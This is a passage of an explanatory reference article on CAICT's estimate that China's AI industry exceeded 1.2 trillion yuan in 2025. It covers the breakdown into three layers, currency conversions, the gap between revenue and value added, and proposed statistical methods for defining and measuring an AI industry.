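# China's estimate that its AI industry exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025

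## What CAICT announced and what the figures mean

China's artificial intelligence (AI) industry includes chip designers, data-centre operators, developers of AI models, and the many firms that build AI into software, phones, cars and factory equipment. Statisticians have no agreed way to measure it, so any figure for the whole industry is an estimate. *人工智能统计与核算问题研究* (彭, 彭 and 陈, 2022), a study of how national accounts might treat AI, found no unified standard in China or abroad. *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (Zhu, Geng and He, 2026) still described an urgent need to settle what such statistics should cover.

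The estimate that Chinese ministers and state media repeat comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). On 3 August 2026, CAICT put the industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan (roughly 170 billion US dollars) in 2025, up 40 percent from 2024.

### The release of 3 August 2026

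CAICT first published the figures in a post of its own, according to IT之家's *中国信通院：2025 年我国人工智能产业规模超 1.2 万亿元，同比增长 40%* (2026), a technology-news item from the same evening. 许 (2026) gives a fuller account for the China News Service in *中国信通院：2025年中国人工智能产业规模超1.2万亿元 同比增40%*. CAICT also counted more than 6,600 AI companies in China as of June 2026, which it put at 15 percent of the world total.

CAICT splits the industry into three layers. The foundation layer, meaning the infrastructure that supports AI models, made up 38 percent of the 2025 total. Models and the software frameworks for building them made up 7 percent, and applications made up the remaining 55 percent. All three layers grew, with models and frameworks growing by far the fastest. Beijing, Guangdong, Shanghai, Zhejiang and Shandong together account for more than 80 percent of the industry.

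"More than 1.2 trillion" yuan is a lower bound, and the actual estimate is probably somewhat higher. *China holds 15% of global AI firms* (TechNode, 2025) gives CAICT's 2024 totals for each layer of the industry, which add up to 907.9 billion yuan. Growth of 40 percent from that base would bring the total to about 1.27 trillion.

The figure of more than 1.2 trillion yuan was public before August. CAICT had forecast it the previous December, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025), and the industry minister, Li Lecheng, presented it as the 2025 result in March. Li also cited more than 6,200 companies at that time, according to CGTN's *MIIT minister* (2026), which differs from the August count.

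The August release pairs a total for 2025, 1.2 trillion yuan, with a count of 6,600 companies taken half a year later. CAICT's annual report on the industry, *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), gives a count of more than 6,000 for the end of 2025. Dividing 1.2 trillion yuan by 6,600 gives about 182 million yuan per company, but that average is wrong because the dates don't match. Using the end-of-2025 count gives about 200 million. Neither average describes a typical firm.

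News reports often merge the dates. 王, 孙 and 杜 (2026), in *我国人工智能核心产业规模超1.2万亿元*, reporting for the state broadcaster on 2 December 2026, gave both numbers as the position "at present". Similarly, *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁* (赛迪智库, 2026), an outlook by another Chinese research institute, gives CAICT's 900 billion yuan estimate for 2024 as the total "as of September 2025" and cites MIIT as the source, even though an annual total has no "as of" date. A newer figure was already available by late November 2026. 申 (2026), in *工信部：今年上半年我国AI核心产业规模预计超7500亿元*, reported that MIIT expected more than 750 billion yuan for the first half of 2026 alone.

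### CAICT and its ministry

CAICT dates from 1957. In a profile carried by GSA, an association of mobile-equipment suppliers, it says it is directly under MIIT and is both a government think tank and an "innovation and development platform for the industry". DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, lists CAICT's work on standards, technical trials and certification, and notes that its leaders write articles giving MIIT's view of particular industries. DigiChina also read CAICT's white papers as partly an effort by MIIT to claim a role in key technologies while other parts of the party-state competed for influence.

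CAICT has dealings with the companies whose business it measures, and it is neither a statistical office nor a detached research group. In May 2026, for example, it invited manufacturers to submit phones, computers, glasses and other devices for testing against new national standards for AI devices. CAICT had been one of the main drafters of those standards, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】信通院啟動人工智能終端智能化分級測試工作，加速新國標落地實施* (2026).

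MIIT is responsible for making the industry grow. It led the writing of *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, which sets out how China plans to use large models in sectors from new materials to semiconductors. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the policy. At the December 2026 conference that 王 and colleagues covered, the ministry promised to continue work on advanced chips and algorithms, and to use a national AI fund to draw in other investors. It began this account of its work with the size of the industry.

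A ministry in this position has reason to favor a large, fast-growing figure, and an institute under it has reason to define "AI" broadly. This is a reason for caution about what the figures include, but it isn't evidence that anyone invented them. CAICT also publishes findings that are unfavorable to China. In a January 2026 report, it put AI investment in the first half of 2025 at $38.1 billion in the United States and only $3.67 billion in China, and found that leading Chinese language models were clearly behind foreign ones in reasoning.

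The relationship does mean that MIIT is not an independent source for the figure. When Zhang Yunming, a vice minister, gave the 1.2 trillion figure at a press conference on 21 January 2026, he credited an estimate by "relevant institutions", according to *中国AIコア産業、2025年の規模は推計1.2兆元超え* (2026) from 人民網日本語版 (the Japanese edition of People's Daily Online). CAICT had published the same threshold as its own forecast a month before. The minister's statement in March, the broadcaster's report in December and the August release most likely all come from a single estimate.

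### Revenue, output value and value added

CAICT's Chinese term is 产业规模, "industry scale", which could mean several things.

Revenue is what firms receive from sales in a period. Output value is the value of what they produce in that period, including goods they have not yet sold, so the two can differ when stocks build up. Both count the full value of a product, including the parts its maker bought. Value added is a producer's output minus the goods and services it bought from others to make it. Suppose a firm buys chips for 70,000 yuan, builds them into a server and sells the server for 100,000 yuan. Its revenue is 100,000 yuan, and its value added is at most 30,000 yuan. If the chip maker belongs to the same industry, adding up the firms' revenues counts the chips twice.

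"Scale" here appears to mean revenue, and the best evidence comes from reports on the 2024 figures. TechNode reported that the infrastructure layer "generated RMB 309.9 billion in revenue", and gave 31.5 billion for models and frameworks and 566.5 billion for applications. Xinhua's *China's AI industry thrives with over 5,300 enterprises* (2025) used both words for the same data, saying that the industry's "scale" exceeded 900 billion yuan, up 24 percent, and that the "revenue" of the three segments rose 54, 18 and 13 percent.

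The headline figure measures the same thing as the layer figures. Each layer's 2024 amount and growth rate imply a combined total of about 729 billion yuan for 2023. The increase from that total to 907.9 billion in 2024 is 24 percent, which matches CAICT's growth rate for "scale".

CGTN, the state broadcaster's international channel, however, called the 2025 total "output value". It gave only the headline number, with no layers or definition, so this looks more like a translator's choice than a different measure. But the revenue reading also rests on English-language news, and the Chinese accounts of the August release use "scale" for both the layers and the total. The total appears to measure revenue, but this evidence doesn't confirm it.

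CAICT's figure has not been presented as value added, so it can't be compared directly with gross domestic product (GDP), which is built from value added. The National Bureau of Statistics' (国家统计局) annual communiqué, *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026), puts China's GDP for 2025 at 140.19 trillion yuan. Dividing CAICT's figure by GDP gives 0.9 percent, but this is not AI's share of the economy, because CAICT's figure still includes everything AI firms bought from their suppliers. If value added were a third of revenue (a ratio chosen purely for illustration), the share would be about 0.3 percent. The growth rates aren't comparable either, because the Bureau's 5.0 percent for GDP is adjusted for prices, whereas a sum of revenues normally is not, and CAICT has not indicated that it made any such adjustment.

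### Core industry, related industries and the missing method

Chinese officials distinguish the core AI industry from AI-related industries. The core consists of firms, or lines of business within firms, whose product is AI or is made mainly for AI, such as a language model, an AI chip or a machine-vision system. AI-related industries are a much wider category, which adds industries AI is linked to or helps to drive. A steelworks that runs its rolling mill with an AI model is a customer of the core industry, so its steel sales do not belong in the core, though a count of related industries might include some of them.

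The August release used the term "the AI industry". CAICT's January report had used "core AI industry" for what is plainly the same series, with the same 2024 total of more than 900 billion yuan and the same 24 percent growth. The People's Daily had also used "core" in December, in *今年人工智能核心产业规模有望超万亿元* (刘, 2025), which described the expected 1.2 trillion yuan as a "preliminary calculation". MIIT returned to "core" in November 2026. The 1.2 trillion yuan figure therefore covers the narrower category and is not comparable with totals for AI-related industries.

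According to TechNode, AI phones, computers and connected vehicles drove the growth of the application layer in 2024, so CAICT's core, though narrower, still extends well into consumer electronics and cars. People outside CAICT can't tell how far. A phone maker's AI revenue might be the full price of every phone with an AI assistant, the extra that buyers pay for the assistant, or only what the firm earns from AI services on the phone. These methods would give very different totals.

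CAICT appears to have published no method that would settle this. Press accounts of the August figures give only the phrase "by calculation". The 67-page January report attributes the total to a CAICT calculation but doesn't explain which firms the institute includes or how it divides the revenue of companies that also do other things. Rules may follow, since CAICT has led the drafting of two standards, one on the boundary of the AI industry and one on what counts as an AI company. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) mentions both standards alongside the August figures.

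Another official body, the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which keeps the country's internet statistics, has published a lower figure. *China's AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (People's Posts and Telecommunications News, 2025) took its headline from a CNNIC report. The figure is 200 billion yuan below CAICT's for 2024. CNNIC may define the industry more narrowly, or the figure may be for 2023 but labelled 2024, since CAICT's own figure for 2023 was about 730 billion yuan. Neither body has published its method, so the reason for the gap is unclear.

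### Why the dollar figures differ

English-language reports convert the 1.2 trillion yuan to between about 166 and 177 billion dollars. The yuan amount is the same in all of them, and only the exchange rate differs. For the August release alone, Tang, writing for the news site ECNS, gave 167 billion dollars, while China Daily (2026) gave 177 billion.

| Report | Date | Billion US dollars | Implied yuan per dollar |
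|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua | December 2025 | 170 | 7.06 |
| CGTN | March 2026 | 165.78 | 7.24 |
| Tang | August 2026 | 167 | 7.19 |
| Xinhua | August 2026 | 176.7 | 6.79 |
| China Daily | August 2026 | 177 | 6.78 |

None of these reports explains its choice of exchange rate. The average rate for 2025 would be sensible for sales spread over that year. A rate from the day of publication brings in currency movements unrelated to the industry.

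Differences in currency conversion distort comparisons between years even more. For 2024, TechNode converted 900 billion yuan to 124 billion dollars and Xinhua to 126.7 billion. Depending on which conversions are compared, the industry appears to have grown by between 31 and 43 percent in 2025. Comparisons between years should use yuan and, where available, CAICT's own growth rate. Even in yuan, the rounded thresholds of 900 billion and 1.2 trillion suggest growth of only 33 percent, while CAICT calculated 40 percent.

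## The three layers and where the 2025 growth came from

CAICT calculated that the industry grew by 40 percent in 2025. The foundation layer grew by 59 percent, models and frameworks by 189 percent, and applications by 22 percent. Models and frameworks grew fastest but didn't add the most money, because the layers differ greatly in size.

### What each layer contains

Press accounts of the August release name the layers but don't list what belongs in them. *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）* (2024), the government's guide to AI standards, has the nearest official description, but it uses four layers instead of three. The foundation layer covers computing power, algorithms and data; the framework layer, the software tools developers use to build models; the model layer, large models and related products; and the application layer, the use of AI in particular industries. CAICT appears to combine the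 framework and model layers.

The guide's list of planned standards puts AI chips, sensors, servers, computing centres, and services that collect and label training data under basic support. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which joins hundreds of AI processors into one computing unit, would belong here. Baidu's PaddlePaddle is a framework, and DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen are models. The guide's AI products and services include robots, vehicles, mobile devices, "digital humans", and services for tasks such as software development and design.

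Some sales could fall into more than one layer. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei run "model as a service" platforms, where customers pay to use a model over the internet. The fee covers both the model and the computers that run it. The guide lists these platforms under products and services, which suggests the application layer, but an analyst could just as reasonably assign them to either of the other two.

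### Why the application share fell

English-language reports of the August release make the application layer's share easy to misread. Xinhua reported it as 55 percent, "up 22 percent year on year", and China Daily used almost the same wording. Taken literally, this means the share itself rose 22 percent, from about 45 percent in 2024.

The application layer's share of the industry fell in 2025 because the layer grew by 22 percent while the industry as a whole grew by 40 percent. Its share was 55 percent, about seven points below the 62 percent implied by the 2024 amounts that TechNode reported. Both 许's Chinese report and Tang's English version give the 22 percent growth and the 55 percent share as separate figures.

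### Rebuilding the total

The August reports give no yuan amounts for the layers, so this reference, not CAICT, calculated the 2025 amounts in the table from the 2024 amounts and the 2025 growth rates. The foundation layer grew 59 percent, from 309.9 billion yuan to about 493 billion. Models and frameworks grew 189 percent, to 2.89 times their 2024 size, which takes them from 31.5 billion to about 91 billion. Applications grew from 566.5 billion to about 691 billion.

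| Layer | 2024 (billion yuan) | Growth | 2025 (billion yuan) | Increase (billion yuan) | Part of the total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 309.9 | 59% | 492.7 | 182.8 | 50% |
| Models and frameworks | 31.5 | 189% | 91.0 | 59.5 | 16% |
| Applications | 566.5 | 22% | 691.1 | 124.6 | 34% |
| Total | 907.9 | 40% | 1,274.9 | 367.0 | 100% |

The total of about 1.27 trillion yuan fits both CAICT's "more than 1.2 trillion" and its growth rate of 40 percent. About half of the increase came from the foundation layer, a third from applications and a sixth from models and frameworks. Models grew more than eight times as fast as applications but added less than half as much money, because they started from a small base.

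That small base also makes the 189 percent growth figure sensitive to how CAICT sorts the revenue. If CAICT had counted another 10 billion yuan of 2025 cloud fees under models instead of the foundation layer, growth in models would have been 221 percent, while growth in the foundation layer would have dropped only from 59 to 56 percent.

The last column of the table shows where sellers booked the extra revenue, which isn't necessarily where the demand began. A cloud company buys chips and rents out computing time, a model developer rents that time and sells access to its model, and a software firm builds the model into a product. Much of the foundation layer's growth may therefore come from sales to the other two layers. Some of it is also investment, since a server sold in 2025 counts in full that year even though it will run for several years.

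### A mismatch of one percentage point

The shares calculated from the rebuilt amounts differ slightly from CAICT's. The foundation layer comes to 38.6 percent, models to 7.1 and applications to 54.2, which round to 39, 7 and 54. CAICT gives 38, 7 and 55.

Rounding in the growth rates can't explain this. Even if applications grew by 22.5 percent and the other two layers grew by half a percentage point less than their published rates, the application share would be only 54.4 percent.

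CAICT may have revised its 2024 figures slightly. *2024年全球人工智能IT总投资规模超3000亿美元* (孙, 2025) reports that Wang Aihua, CAICT's deputy chief engineer, had presented the 2024 estimate by late September 2025. That left most of a year for corrections before the August release. Raising the 2024 application figure by about 7 billion yuan, just over 1 percent, would produce all three published shares. CAICT may also have dropped the decimals from the first two shares and given applications the remainder, since 100 minus 38 minus 7 is 55.

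The main result holds either way, because it can be derived from the August percentages without any 2024 amounts. If the 2025 industry is set at 100, the foundation layer is 38, and dividing that by 1.59 gives its 2024 size as 23.9. The same step gives 2.4 for models and 45.1 for applications. The 2024 total was therefore 71.4, and growth from 71.4 to 100 is 40 percent. By this calculation, the foundation layer supplied 49 percent of the increase, applications 35 percent and models 16 percent. CAICT's percentages are consistent with each other, but that doesn't show that the revenue estimates behind them are right.

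### Why growth was faster than in 2024

The industry grew by 24 percent in 2024. The foundation layer's growth rate rose only slightly, from 54 percent that year to 59 percent in 2025. Growth in applications rose from 13 to 22 percent, and growth in models and frameworks rose from 18 to 189 percent.

Growth was more widely spread in 2025 than in 2024, when the foundation layer supplied about 61 percent of the industry's new revenue and models less than 3 percent. The industry's growth rate rose by about 16 percentage points between the two years. Models account for roughly 6 of those points, more than a third, although they supplied only a sixth of the new revenue in 2025. The other two layers account for about 5 points each. The foundation layer contributed mostly because it had become a larger part of the industry, rather than because its own growth had sped up.

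Chinese institutions give several explanations for the year's growth, without attaching amounts in yuan to any of them. 赛迪智库 credited the maturing use of generative models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, along with the government's "AI Plus" policy of spreading AI through the economy. The timing makes the models the more likely explanation, because DeepSeek surged in popularity at the start of the year. The State Council issued its main AI Plus document in August 2025, as 孙 noted, so it could have affected sales only in the last few months of the year.

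Cloud companies quickly improved their platforms to cope with a jump in demand, according to CAICT's January report. CAICT expected customers' use of models on public clouds to grow more than sixteenfold in 2025. It tracked 11 platforms that offered the DeepSeek-R1 model. Between February and September, the average success rate for requests rose from 87 to over 99 percent, and the wait for the first piece of a reply fell from about three seconds to one.

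Ten of those 11 platforms belonged to companies other than DeepSeek, which had released the model for anyone to run. Much of the revenue from DeepSeek's popularity must therefore have gone to firms that host models or supply the hardware, and some of it probably belongs to the foundation layer. CAICT's report also describes machines that companies can buy to run a model on their own premises. One uses eight of Baidu's Kunlun P800 chips to run the full version of R1. The model creates the demand for such a machine, but the sale would most naturally count as foundation-layer revenue.

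Vice minister Zhang Yunming told reporters that Chinese companies had launched several AI chips during 2025, according to Evelyn's *Chinese AI firms top 6,000 in 2025* (2026). In CAICT's tests, some Chinese chips ran R1 about as accurately as systems built on Nvidia's H800. That accuracy could have helped domestic suppliers gain sales, but neither source reports how much they sold.

In February 2025, the market researcher IDC and the server maker Inspur expected growth in China's AI computing market to slow from 86.9 percent in 2024 to 36.2 percent in 2025, 谷 reported. Growth in CAICT's foundation layer sped up instead. The forecast may have missed the demand that followed DeepSeek's rise, but the two series also measure different things. IDC and Inspur put the 2024 market at 19 billion dollars, or roughly 137 billion yuan, less than half of CAICT's foundation layer. The rest of that layer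 might include data services and chips sold to server makers, but CAICT has given no breakdown.

In the application layer, CAICT found that production and manufacturing had risen from 19.9 to 25.9 percent of large-model application cases and that this had driven the industry's growth, according to the People's Daily. This is weak evidence about revenue, because a case can be a small trial or a contract worth millions of yuan, and a larger share doesn't show how much the total number of cases grew. And CAICT's own January report found that AI spreads fastest and brings its clearest commercial returns in services.

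### Phones, computers and cars

Phones, computers and connected vehicles drove the application layer's growth in 2024 and may make up a large part of the layer. Xinhua described these products as growing rapidly, but the whole layer grew by only 13 percent that year, so either these devices were still a modest part of it or other applications were growing slowly.

CAICT has published no amount for any type of device, but it can't be including the full price of connected vehicles unless it treats only a small minority of Chinese-made cars as connected. At an assumed 150,000 yuan each, 4.6 million cars would account for the entire application layer in 2025, and Chinese factories make several times that number in a year.

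Phones and computers are harder to rule out. 王 and colleagues quoted an MIIT official who put shipments of AI phones, AI computers and other smart devices at more than 100 million in the first half of 2026. If each sold for 2,000 yuan (again an assumption), they would add 200 billion yuan if CAICT counted the full price, but only 10 billion if it counted just the extra, say 100 yuan, that a buyer pays for the AI features. MIIT expected the whole industry to reach more than 750 billion yuan in those six months, so the devices could make up about a quarter of the total or little more than 1 percent.

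Smart glasses, which officials often mention alongside phones, barely affect the total. Evelyn's report puts shipments at 1.78 million in the first three quarters of 2025, nearly 80 percent of them AI glasses. Even at 2,000 yuan each, those AI glasses would have brought in less than 3 billion yuan.

The definition of an AI device was also unsettled in 2025, the year CAICT measured. 赛迪智库's *人工智能手机产业研究报告* (2025), a study of AI phones, begins by defining the product and lists building an industry consensus among its aims. The government released a national standard for grading such devices only in May 2026, according to CGTN's *China unveils new national standards for AI terminal intelligence grading* (2026). CAICT's 1.2 trillion yuan estimate was already in circulation by then.

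Later estimates could use the new grades, which would probably narrow the count. By October 2026 the standards covered seven types of device, including phones, computers, televisions and glasses. According to *去年AI核心产业规模超万亿元，工信部：让更多智能好物摆上货架* (陈, 2026), just over 100 products had reached the "assistive" grade, which is for devices that can understand what a user wants and offer help unprompted. MIIT's shipment figure of 100 million covers smart devices of all kinds, not only those with that grade.

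MIIT also plans to use trade-in programs to speed up sales of AI phones and computers, 陈 reported. If CAICT counts the full price of a device, each buyer who replaces an ordinary phone with an AI phone adds to the measured size of the AI industry, even if total phone sales don't rise. Some of the application layer's 22 percent growth in 2025 may have come from such replacements.

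## How an AI industry can be defined and measured

The question of how much of an AI phone's price to count arises in similar forms across the whole industry. A statistician measuring coal mining can start from an existing list of mines, but nobody keeps such a list for AI. Anyone who wants a total must decide which products are AI, find the firms that sell them, and choose how much of each firm's revenue to include.

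### Why the industry codes have no AI sector

China's statisticians sort businesses by a national classification, GB/T 4754-2017, that gives each industry a four-digit code, such as 3973 for integrated circuit manufacturing and 6511 for basic software development. AI has no code of its own, and its products fall under dozens of others.

Industry codes classify a business by its main activity, which the *System of National Accounts 2008*, the international standard for measuring GDP, defines as the activity that contributes most to its value added. Suppose a company gets 60 percent of its value added from online games and 40 percent from an AI cloud service. The company is classified under games, and its AI business does not appear in the industry data. If the AI service later grows to 51 percent, the whole company, including its games business, moves to the AI service's industry.

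Statisticians can sometimes avoid this by splitting a company into units that each do one thing. *Research on Statistics and Accounting of Artificial Intelligence* (人工智能统计与核算问题研究), a 2022 study by Peng, Peng and Chen, argues that AI makes such splitting unusually hard because producing it tends to involve several units. AI also rarely exists apart from some other product. A voice assistant such as Apple's Siri can't run without a phone or another device, and a buyer pays one price for both, so the price doesn't show what the assistant alone is worth.

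The international rulebook has no separate entry for AI either. In November 2021 the Advisory Expert Group on National Accounts, which advises the bodies that maintain the rulebook, discussed a proposal to add AI to the asset class that holds software and databases. The proposal defined AI as a kind of computer program. It noted that definitions of AI include hardware, but covered only software for practical reasons. The group wanted to record AI as an asset, not to measure an industry. An industry total based on this definition would leave out AI chips and servers, which probably make up much of CAICT's foundation layer.

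### Whole firms or only their AI business

Statisticians who agree on what AI is can still get very different totals from the same company, depending on whether they count all its revenue or only its AI revenue. A hypothetical company has revenue of 10 billion yuan, including 3 billion from AI. If its AI revenue rises to 4.5 billion the next year and its other revenue stays the same, its total revenue grows by 15% and its AI revenue by 50%.

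| Counting rule | First year (billion yuan) | Second year (billion yuan) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's whole revenue | 10 | 11.5 | 15% |
| Only its AI revenue | 3 | 4.5 | 50% |
| Whole revenue, once AI passes 35% of sales | 0 | 11.5 | New entry |

Under the last rule, the industry's measured size grows by 11.5 billion yuan, although AI sales rose by only 1.5 billion. A threshold of this kind is simple to apply because it requires only one decision per firm, but in a fast-growing field many firms may cross it in the same year.

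The total revenue of AI firms is the easiest figure to collect because firms already report it. Their revenue from AI alone is closer to what most readers think an "AI industry" figure means, but firms would have to report it separately and could count loosely related sales as AI.

### Whole industries plus a keyword search

Zhu and colleagues give the fullest public account of how Chinese statisticians might define and measure the AI industry. One of the three, Yunjie Geng, works at the National Bureau of Statistics' research institute, and the other two are at Zhejiang Gongshang University. Their paper is a research proposal with a regional trial. The Bureau has not adopted it as an official classification, as far as the paper shows, and nothing links it to CAICT's estimate.

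They first separate a core AI industry, which makes AI products and services, from an "application industry" of businesses that use AI. They leave the application industry for later, "when conditions mature". MIIT also calls the industry behind the 1.2 trillion yuan figure "core", but the two definitions may cover different firms.

Zhu and colleagues draw on the government's guide to AI standards to decide what belongs in the industry's core. CSET translated the guide as MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024). The guide separates frameworks from models, but Zhu and colleagues merge them because frameworks supply the algorithms developers use to train models, and a statistician can't easily tell where one product ends and the other begins. Their four categories are computing power services, data services, algorithm models, and intelligent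 terminals, which are devices with AI built in, such as drones and robots.

They then find the firms in two ways. One is to count every firm with an industry's code when they judge that the entire industry belongs to the core. Each code must also fall within the Bureau's 2021 classification of the digital economy. Using these codes is practical because firms already report to the Bureau under them.

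For all other firms, a computer searches each firm's description of its main business or main products for terms from a 110-term dictionary and lists the firms that match. Government departments then confirm whether each listed firm does core AI business and assign it to one of the four categories. The method doesn't divide a firm's revenue between AI and other business, so all of a confirmed firm's revenue apparently counts.

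Some of the terms are specific to AI, such as "deep neural networks", "AI chips" and "facial recognition". Others, such as "big data", "cloud computing", "database" and "integrated circuits", cover most of the computing business. A distributor of chips for washing machines or a firm that maintains hospital databases would match the dictionary. The dictionary also includes "blockchain", the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies, which doesn't need AI.

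The dictionary is also dated. It includes "support vector machine" and "long short-term memory", two techniques that were prominent before today's language models, but not "large model" or "generative AI". A chatbot developer would still match if its description mentioned "artificial intelligence" or "natural language processing", as most such descriptions probably do.

Confirmation by officials should remove the washing-machine distributor, but it can't add firms that the search missed. The paper gives neither the criteria that officials apply nor the number of candidates they reject, and two departments could reasonably disagree about the same company. More importantly, nobody checks the firms that are included because of their industry code, and those codes let in a very broad range of firms.

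### What the catalogue takes in

The appendix to the paper lists the industries that count in full. There are 29.

| Category | Number of codes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power services | 9 | Integrated circuit design and manufacturing, computer manufacturing, internet access |
| Data services | 6 | Internet search, data storage, digital content for animation and games |
| Algorithm models | 7 | Support software, financial information services, internet platforms |
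| Intelligent terminals | 7 | Drones, industrial robots, wearable devices, 3D printers |

The core AI industry therefore includes every laptop factory and internet access provider. One code covers "internet lifestyle service platforms", a title broad enough to include food delivery and ride hailing. These platforms use AI heavily, but their customers are paying for meals and rides.

The catalogue has no code for application software, phones or cars, which are likelier candidates. A company that writes AI software for hospitals may have to enter through the keyword search, while a maker of ordinary desktop computers enters automatically. Phones and connected vehicles would also depend on keywords and official approval.

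Four years earlier, Peng and colleagues went through the same national codes and marked each industry that is only partly AI. They treated six of these 29 industries as wholly AI: industrial robots, wearables, smart in-vehicle devices, drones, consumer service robots and other smart consumer devices. None of the six is a software industry. They marked another 22 as partial, either individually or as part of a wider group, and left out digital content for animation and games.

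Their approach seems the more accurate of the two, but it is much harder to use because marking an industry as partly AI doesn't show whether AI makes up 5 percent of it or 80. Zhu and colleagues avoid that question by counting whole industries, but as a result their core includes a great deal of ordinary computing.

### The results for "Region A"

Zhu and colleagues tried their method on 2024 data for a place they call only "Region A". It is probably Zhejiang, since the appendix is headed "Zhejiang Province" and two of them work there. The number of firms rose 14.7 percent over the year and operating revenue rose 11.6 percent, but total profit fell 2.1 percent. Computing power services made a loss, and profit in intelligent terminals fell 8.4 percent.

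The paper gives no amounts in yuan, but its percentages imply that revenue per firm fell by about 3 percent, because the number of firms grew faster than total revenue. Profit per yuan of revenue fell by about 12 percent. Heavy earlier spending on research and development may explain the weak profits, as the paper says, but a category that combines chip factories, computer makers and internet providers could also lose money for reasons that have little to do with AI.

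Revenue in Region A grew at less than half the 24 percent rate that CAICT reported nationally for the same year. The two figures are compatible, because a single region can differ from the country, and including large, mature businesses such as computer manufacturing would lower the overall growth rate even if AI itself grew rapidly. A broad definition can therefore increase the industry's measured size while lowering its measured growth.

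The paper also gives modest support for reading CAICT's total as revenue. CAICT calls what it measures "scale". The paper, whose authors include an official statistician, reports the number of firms and their operating revenue under a heading about the industry's scale.

CAICT can't have counted whole industries in this way, because its total is far too small. China exported 1.44 trillion yuan of integrated circuits and 1.45 trillion yuan of computers and their parts in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' communiqué. Either amount exceeds CAICT's total for the AI industry. Chinese plants may only have packaged or assembled some of those goods, but a count of whole industries would also include sales within China and 27 other industries. CAICT must therefore be selecting firms more narrowly, counting only part of their revenue, or both.

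### A satellite account for AI

Peng and colleagues sort AI activity into three levels, aiming to measure it in a way that fits with GDP. The foundation level covers infrastructure, data, algorithms, computing power, basic research, and support such as installation and training. The product level covers goods and services with AI in them, such as robots, smart devices and speech systems. The application level covers the use of AI in older industries, from farming to government.

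The application level includes both shallow and deep use of AI. A hotel robot that delivers meals is shallow use, because the hotel works much as it did before. A factory that reorganizes production around AI is deep use. Even a deep user still sells products such as cars or steel, so not all of its output should be counted as AI.

Their application level differs from CAICT's application layer. For example, an AI phone is an application in CAICT's scheme but a product in theirs. Their total for the AI industry includes the foundation level and AI goods and services, and they list the application level in a separate column.

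The proposed way to turn the classification into figures is a satellite account, a set of tables that uses the concepts of the national accounts but is kept separate from them. This lets statisticians study one subject without changing how GDP is measured. Researchers have designed similar accounts for research and development and for the digital economy.

One table records each branch's value added, both gross and net of wear on buildings and equipment. Another table sets the supply of AI products, from Chinese producers and imports, against their use by other producers, consumers, investors, government and foreign buyers. Supply and use must balance, which provides a check that a simple sum of revenues lacks. If sellers reported selling far more AI servers than buyers reported buying, statisticians would know one of the figures was wrong. A final table shows how much the AI industries contribute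 to GDP.

The supply and use table also separates AI that a firm buys from AI that it develops itself. If a bank's engineers build a fraud detection model that the bank doesn't sell, a sum of AI revenues excludes that work, even if it cost hundreds of millions of yuan. National accounts can treat the work as production for the firm's own use. Revenue can therefore understate AI activity as well as overstate it, and the understatement may be large for banks and internet companies with their own AI teams.

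The tables in the 2022 study are blank because no official survey in China collected the data to fill them. The Bureau's special statistics on new industries and business models covered very few AI products, and Peng and colleagues found data from private research firms either too expensive or withheld as commercial secrets. They recommended adding an AI section to official business surveys, mostly with yes-or-no questions, as the European Union did in 2021. Such questions would show how many firms use AI and why, but not the sales and purchases needed to fill the tables.

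They also left open how to value AI that nobody sells. An accountant could use its cost, the market price of something similar, or the income it is likely to bring. Depreciation is also difficult because, unlike a machine, which loses value with age, an AI system may gain value as it learns from more data.

### How revenue counts the same chip several times

The difference between revenue and value added grows as the supply chain gets longer. In a hypothetical example, a chip maker sells a chip for 40 yuan to a server maker, which sells a server for 60. A cloud company uses the server to provide a service for 100, and a software company uses that service in a product it sells to a consumer for 130.

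| Seller | Revenue (yuan) | Paid to the previous seller (yuan) | Value added (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Server maker | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Cloud company | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Software company | 130 | 100 | 30 |
| Total | 330 | 200 | 130 |

The four firms have combined revenue of 330 yuan, but the consumer pays only 130, which is also the total value added. Each firm's revenue includes the price of the chip, so the sum counts it four times.

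The example assumes that the chip maker buys nothing from other firms and that the server wears out within the year. Real servers last longer, and national accountants treat them as investment rather than subtracting their price from the cloud company's output. Gross value added would then be 190 yuan (60 for the server and 130 for the software), still far below 330. Subtracting 60 for the worn-out server brings net value added back to 130.

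Summed revenue also depends on ownership. If the cloud company bought the server maker and built its own servers, the server sale would no longer count as revenue, and the total would fall to 270 yuan. Value added would still be 130 yuan because production would be unchanged.

Adding a firm to the chain has the opposite effect. If a reseller bought the software for 130 yuan and sold it for 140, summed revenue would rise by 42 percent, to 470 yuan, while value added would rise by 8 percent. No real industry would change so abruptly, but AI supply chains have been gaining firms, with separate companies now renting out computers, hosting other developers' models and building products on those models. This alone can account for some of the growth in a revenue total.

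If the chip were imported, the Chinese firms' revenue would fall by about 12%, from 330 to 290 yuan, but the value added in China would fall by about 31%, from 130 to 90 yuan. A data centre full of Nvidia processors can therefore add much more to Chinese AI revenue than to Chinese production.

CAICT's three layers follow a chain of this kind, from chips and servers to finished applications. CAICT hasn't reported removing sales between AI firms from its total. Unless it does, the total counts some value more than once, both within layers and between them.

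### What share of GDP the industry might have

CAICT's estimate of 1.2 trillion yuan equals 0.86 percent of China's 2025 GDP of 140.19 trillion yuan, but this compares revenue with value added. Official data for larger industries show how misleading this can be.

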